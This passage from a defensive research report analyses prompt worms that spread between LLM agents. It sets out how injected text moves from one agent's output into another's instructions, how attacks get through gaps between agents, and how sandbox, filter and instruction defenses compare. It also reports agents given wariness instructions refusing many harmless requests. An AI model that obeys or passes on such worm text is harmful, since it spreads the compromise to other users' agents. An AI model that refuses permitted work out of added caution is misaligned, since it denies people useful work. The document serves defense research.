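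A worm depends on this kind of step, in which one agent's output becomes another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the gap exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents if some tool returns untrusted data and users can freely ask for tasks that pass the data along. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries written instructions, and software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planning model.

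The team tested all three arrangements on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Each figure in the table comes from 949 attacks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
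| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% average probably makes CaMeL in each agent look safer than it is. All the successful attacks went through the gap between agents, which the benchmark's attacks were not written to exploit, so an attacker who targeted that gap would probably succeed more often. The 0% for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL also calls for caution because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model it tested.

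Multi-CaMeL's guarantee is stronger evidence than its test score because it covers texts nobody has tried. Unlike the plan-first design described earlier, Multi-CaMeL also prevents an agent from planning from a worm's text received from another agent, though the text can still travel between them as data. The guarantee depends on software that tracks every influence on a piece of data, but the current version misses some indirect influences. The guarantee also doesn't protect agents outside the system that receive the text by email.

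The design has been tested only in hierarchies, where each agent takes instructions from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave agents that communicate as equals for future work. Among equals, it is less clear whose messages should count as instructions. AgentWorm spread among such agents, and a worm on a public forum would too.

### What defenses cost in useful work

Separating plans from data made agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to finalize its plan before it saw any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, it could not add a step when a result showed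 that the task needed one.

Zhang and colleagues report no comparable figures for their sandbox. An agent whose file changes disappear after each session presumably can't keep notes or new skills in those files, which could be a major drawback for a personal assistant that is supposed to learn its owner's habits. The team found complaints about OpenClaw's command approvals. One operator, who said the approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day, went back to a less secure setting.

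Soft layers have costs too, and these add up as defenders stack them. Suppose three filters each wrongly block 5% of legitimate messages, independently of one another. Together they block

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

or about 14%. A task that needs four messages to get through all three filters would lose at least one of them 46% of the time. The loss is smaller if the filters object to the same messages, and at best stays at 5% per message. It can also be larger than the separate rates suggest, as it was for Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack of jailbreak safeguards.

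Written instructions can also make agents suspicious of one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction that could spread to the others and cause an explosion. The study tested one defense that added safety instructions and another, called a vaccine, that gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. Separately, it measured how often agents with each defense accepted unusual but harmless requests.

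| Defense | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instructions to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instructions to be wary and alert others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions roughly halved the number of explosions, but agents also turned down many more harmless requests. The last of the vaccines did at least as well against the attack, with no measurable loss of cooperation. These are averages, and results varied widely between models. With instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions in 72 simulations, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% or 17%, depending on the instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had more explosions with the instructions than without them.

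These models are now old, and Peigné and colleagues used only 12 simple attacks, not tailored to the vaccines. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of how well agents work together. Still, the result shows that soft layers with similar protection can have very different side effects, so a defender who measures only attack success may pick one that reduces cooperation more than necessary. EVOMAL's counter-prompt was another soft layer with small side effects.

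### How many agents need protection

A control that works perfectly on one agent does nothing for agents that don't use it. Suppose a share v of agents has perfect protection and agents mix evenly. Only a share 1 − v of an infected agent's contacts can catch the worm, so R falls to R(1 − v), and the outbreak dies out if

v ≥ 1 − 1/R

That comes to about 69% at an R of 3.25. The rate at which agents pass the worm on gives an R of 3.8, which raises the figure to about 74%.

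Actual use was far below this. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. Of the 82 they could analyze, none enabled the sandbox, three restricted commands, and 51 required authentication. Authentication controls who can connect to the agent but doesn't stop a worm arriving in a message the agent is allowed to read. If the files were a random sample, sandbox use would almost certainly be below 4%. The sample isn't random, because many files are templates and people who publish their configurations may be unusual, but the bias would have to be enormous for the true rate to be 69%.

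Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to turn the sandbox on by default. This could increase coverage faster than persuading operators one at a time, unless the sandbox disrupts so much work that they turn it off.

Sandboxing 69% of agents may not be enough. At the 5% cleanup rate discussed earlier, an infected agent could reach about 100 others. With a success rate of 0.65, R is then 65, and the required coverage is 98.5%. Coverage of 69% can also fail if unprotected agents mostly contact each other. If 60% of an unprotected agent's contacts are with other unprotected agents, R among them is 3.25 × 0.6 = 1.95, and the worm keeps spreading.

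*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reached a similar conclusion about earlier internet worms. The researchers simulated a worm like Code-Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in 2001, and tested defenses that block traffic from infected machines or filter out messages that match the worm. To prevent widespread infection, these defenses had to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all paths across the internet. For most realistic deployments, the researchers could find a faster worm that the defenses would not contain.

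The two coverage figures measure different things, since one filter on a network path can protect many machines. Moore and colleagues also argue that worms undermine most earlier threshold arguments, because worms infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than earlier computer viruses did, while people repair machines no faster. After Code-Red, most machines took 16 days to get the necessary repair. A prompt worm that spreads between automated agents could also spread faster than people can respond. Controls that are already in place when a worm arrives, such as a sandbox or a limit on total contacts, don't depend on how quickly people respond.

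Moore and colleagues also warn against designing for an average outbreak. In their simulations, the same worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average after four hours, but defenders who wanted to be prepared for 95% of outbreaks had to plan for up to 80%. The results varied because of chance early in each outbreak.

### Combining soft and hard controls

Defenders who can't sandbox every agent can use soft layers to reduce the number that need a sandbox. The table illustrates this with AgentWorm's overall success rates, which were 0.65 without instructions and 0.37 with the strictest ones. The table assumes a perfect sandbox, even mixing and the stated number of contacts over the whole infection.

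| Contacts | R without instructions | Sandbox coverage needed | R with instructions | Sandbox coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 23% | 0.74 | None |
| 5 | 3.25 | 69% | 1.85 | 46% |
| 10 | 6.50 | 85% | 3.70 | 73% |

Instructions alone keep the reproduction number below one only when agents have very few contacts. With five contacts, they still let almost a quarter of the population go without a sandbox. This benefit is less secure than the sandbox's protection, because a better-written worm could eliminate it.

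Protecting the agents with the most contacts first is also much more efficient. In the earlier example, 5% of agents were hubs with 100 links each, and R was 7.2. Sandboxing agents at random would require covering 86% of them to bring R down to 1. Sandboxing only the hubs would lower R to about 0.03, because the remaining agents have only two links each and most of those lead to hubs. This advantage depends on links being two-way, as in the example, and on defenders knowing which agents are hubs.

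The tests therefore support a hard limit on what untrusted text can write or command, starting with well-connected agents, and a cap on contacts. Low-overhead soft layers that target copying can reduce spread among agents that must stay more flexible, and blocking commands would limit the damage from any remaining infections. None of these studies tested the whole combination. Zhang and colleagues paired the sandbox only with command blocking, which could not improve on the sandbox's score of zero.

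The most important missing test would study agents that keep talking in the same conversation while their tools run in a sandbox. If an infected agent passes the worm to even two others before its session ends, and each of them does the same, the worm can keep spreading without writing to a configuration file. The test should record how much useful work the agents complete, since operators have already abandoned controls that interfered with their work.
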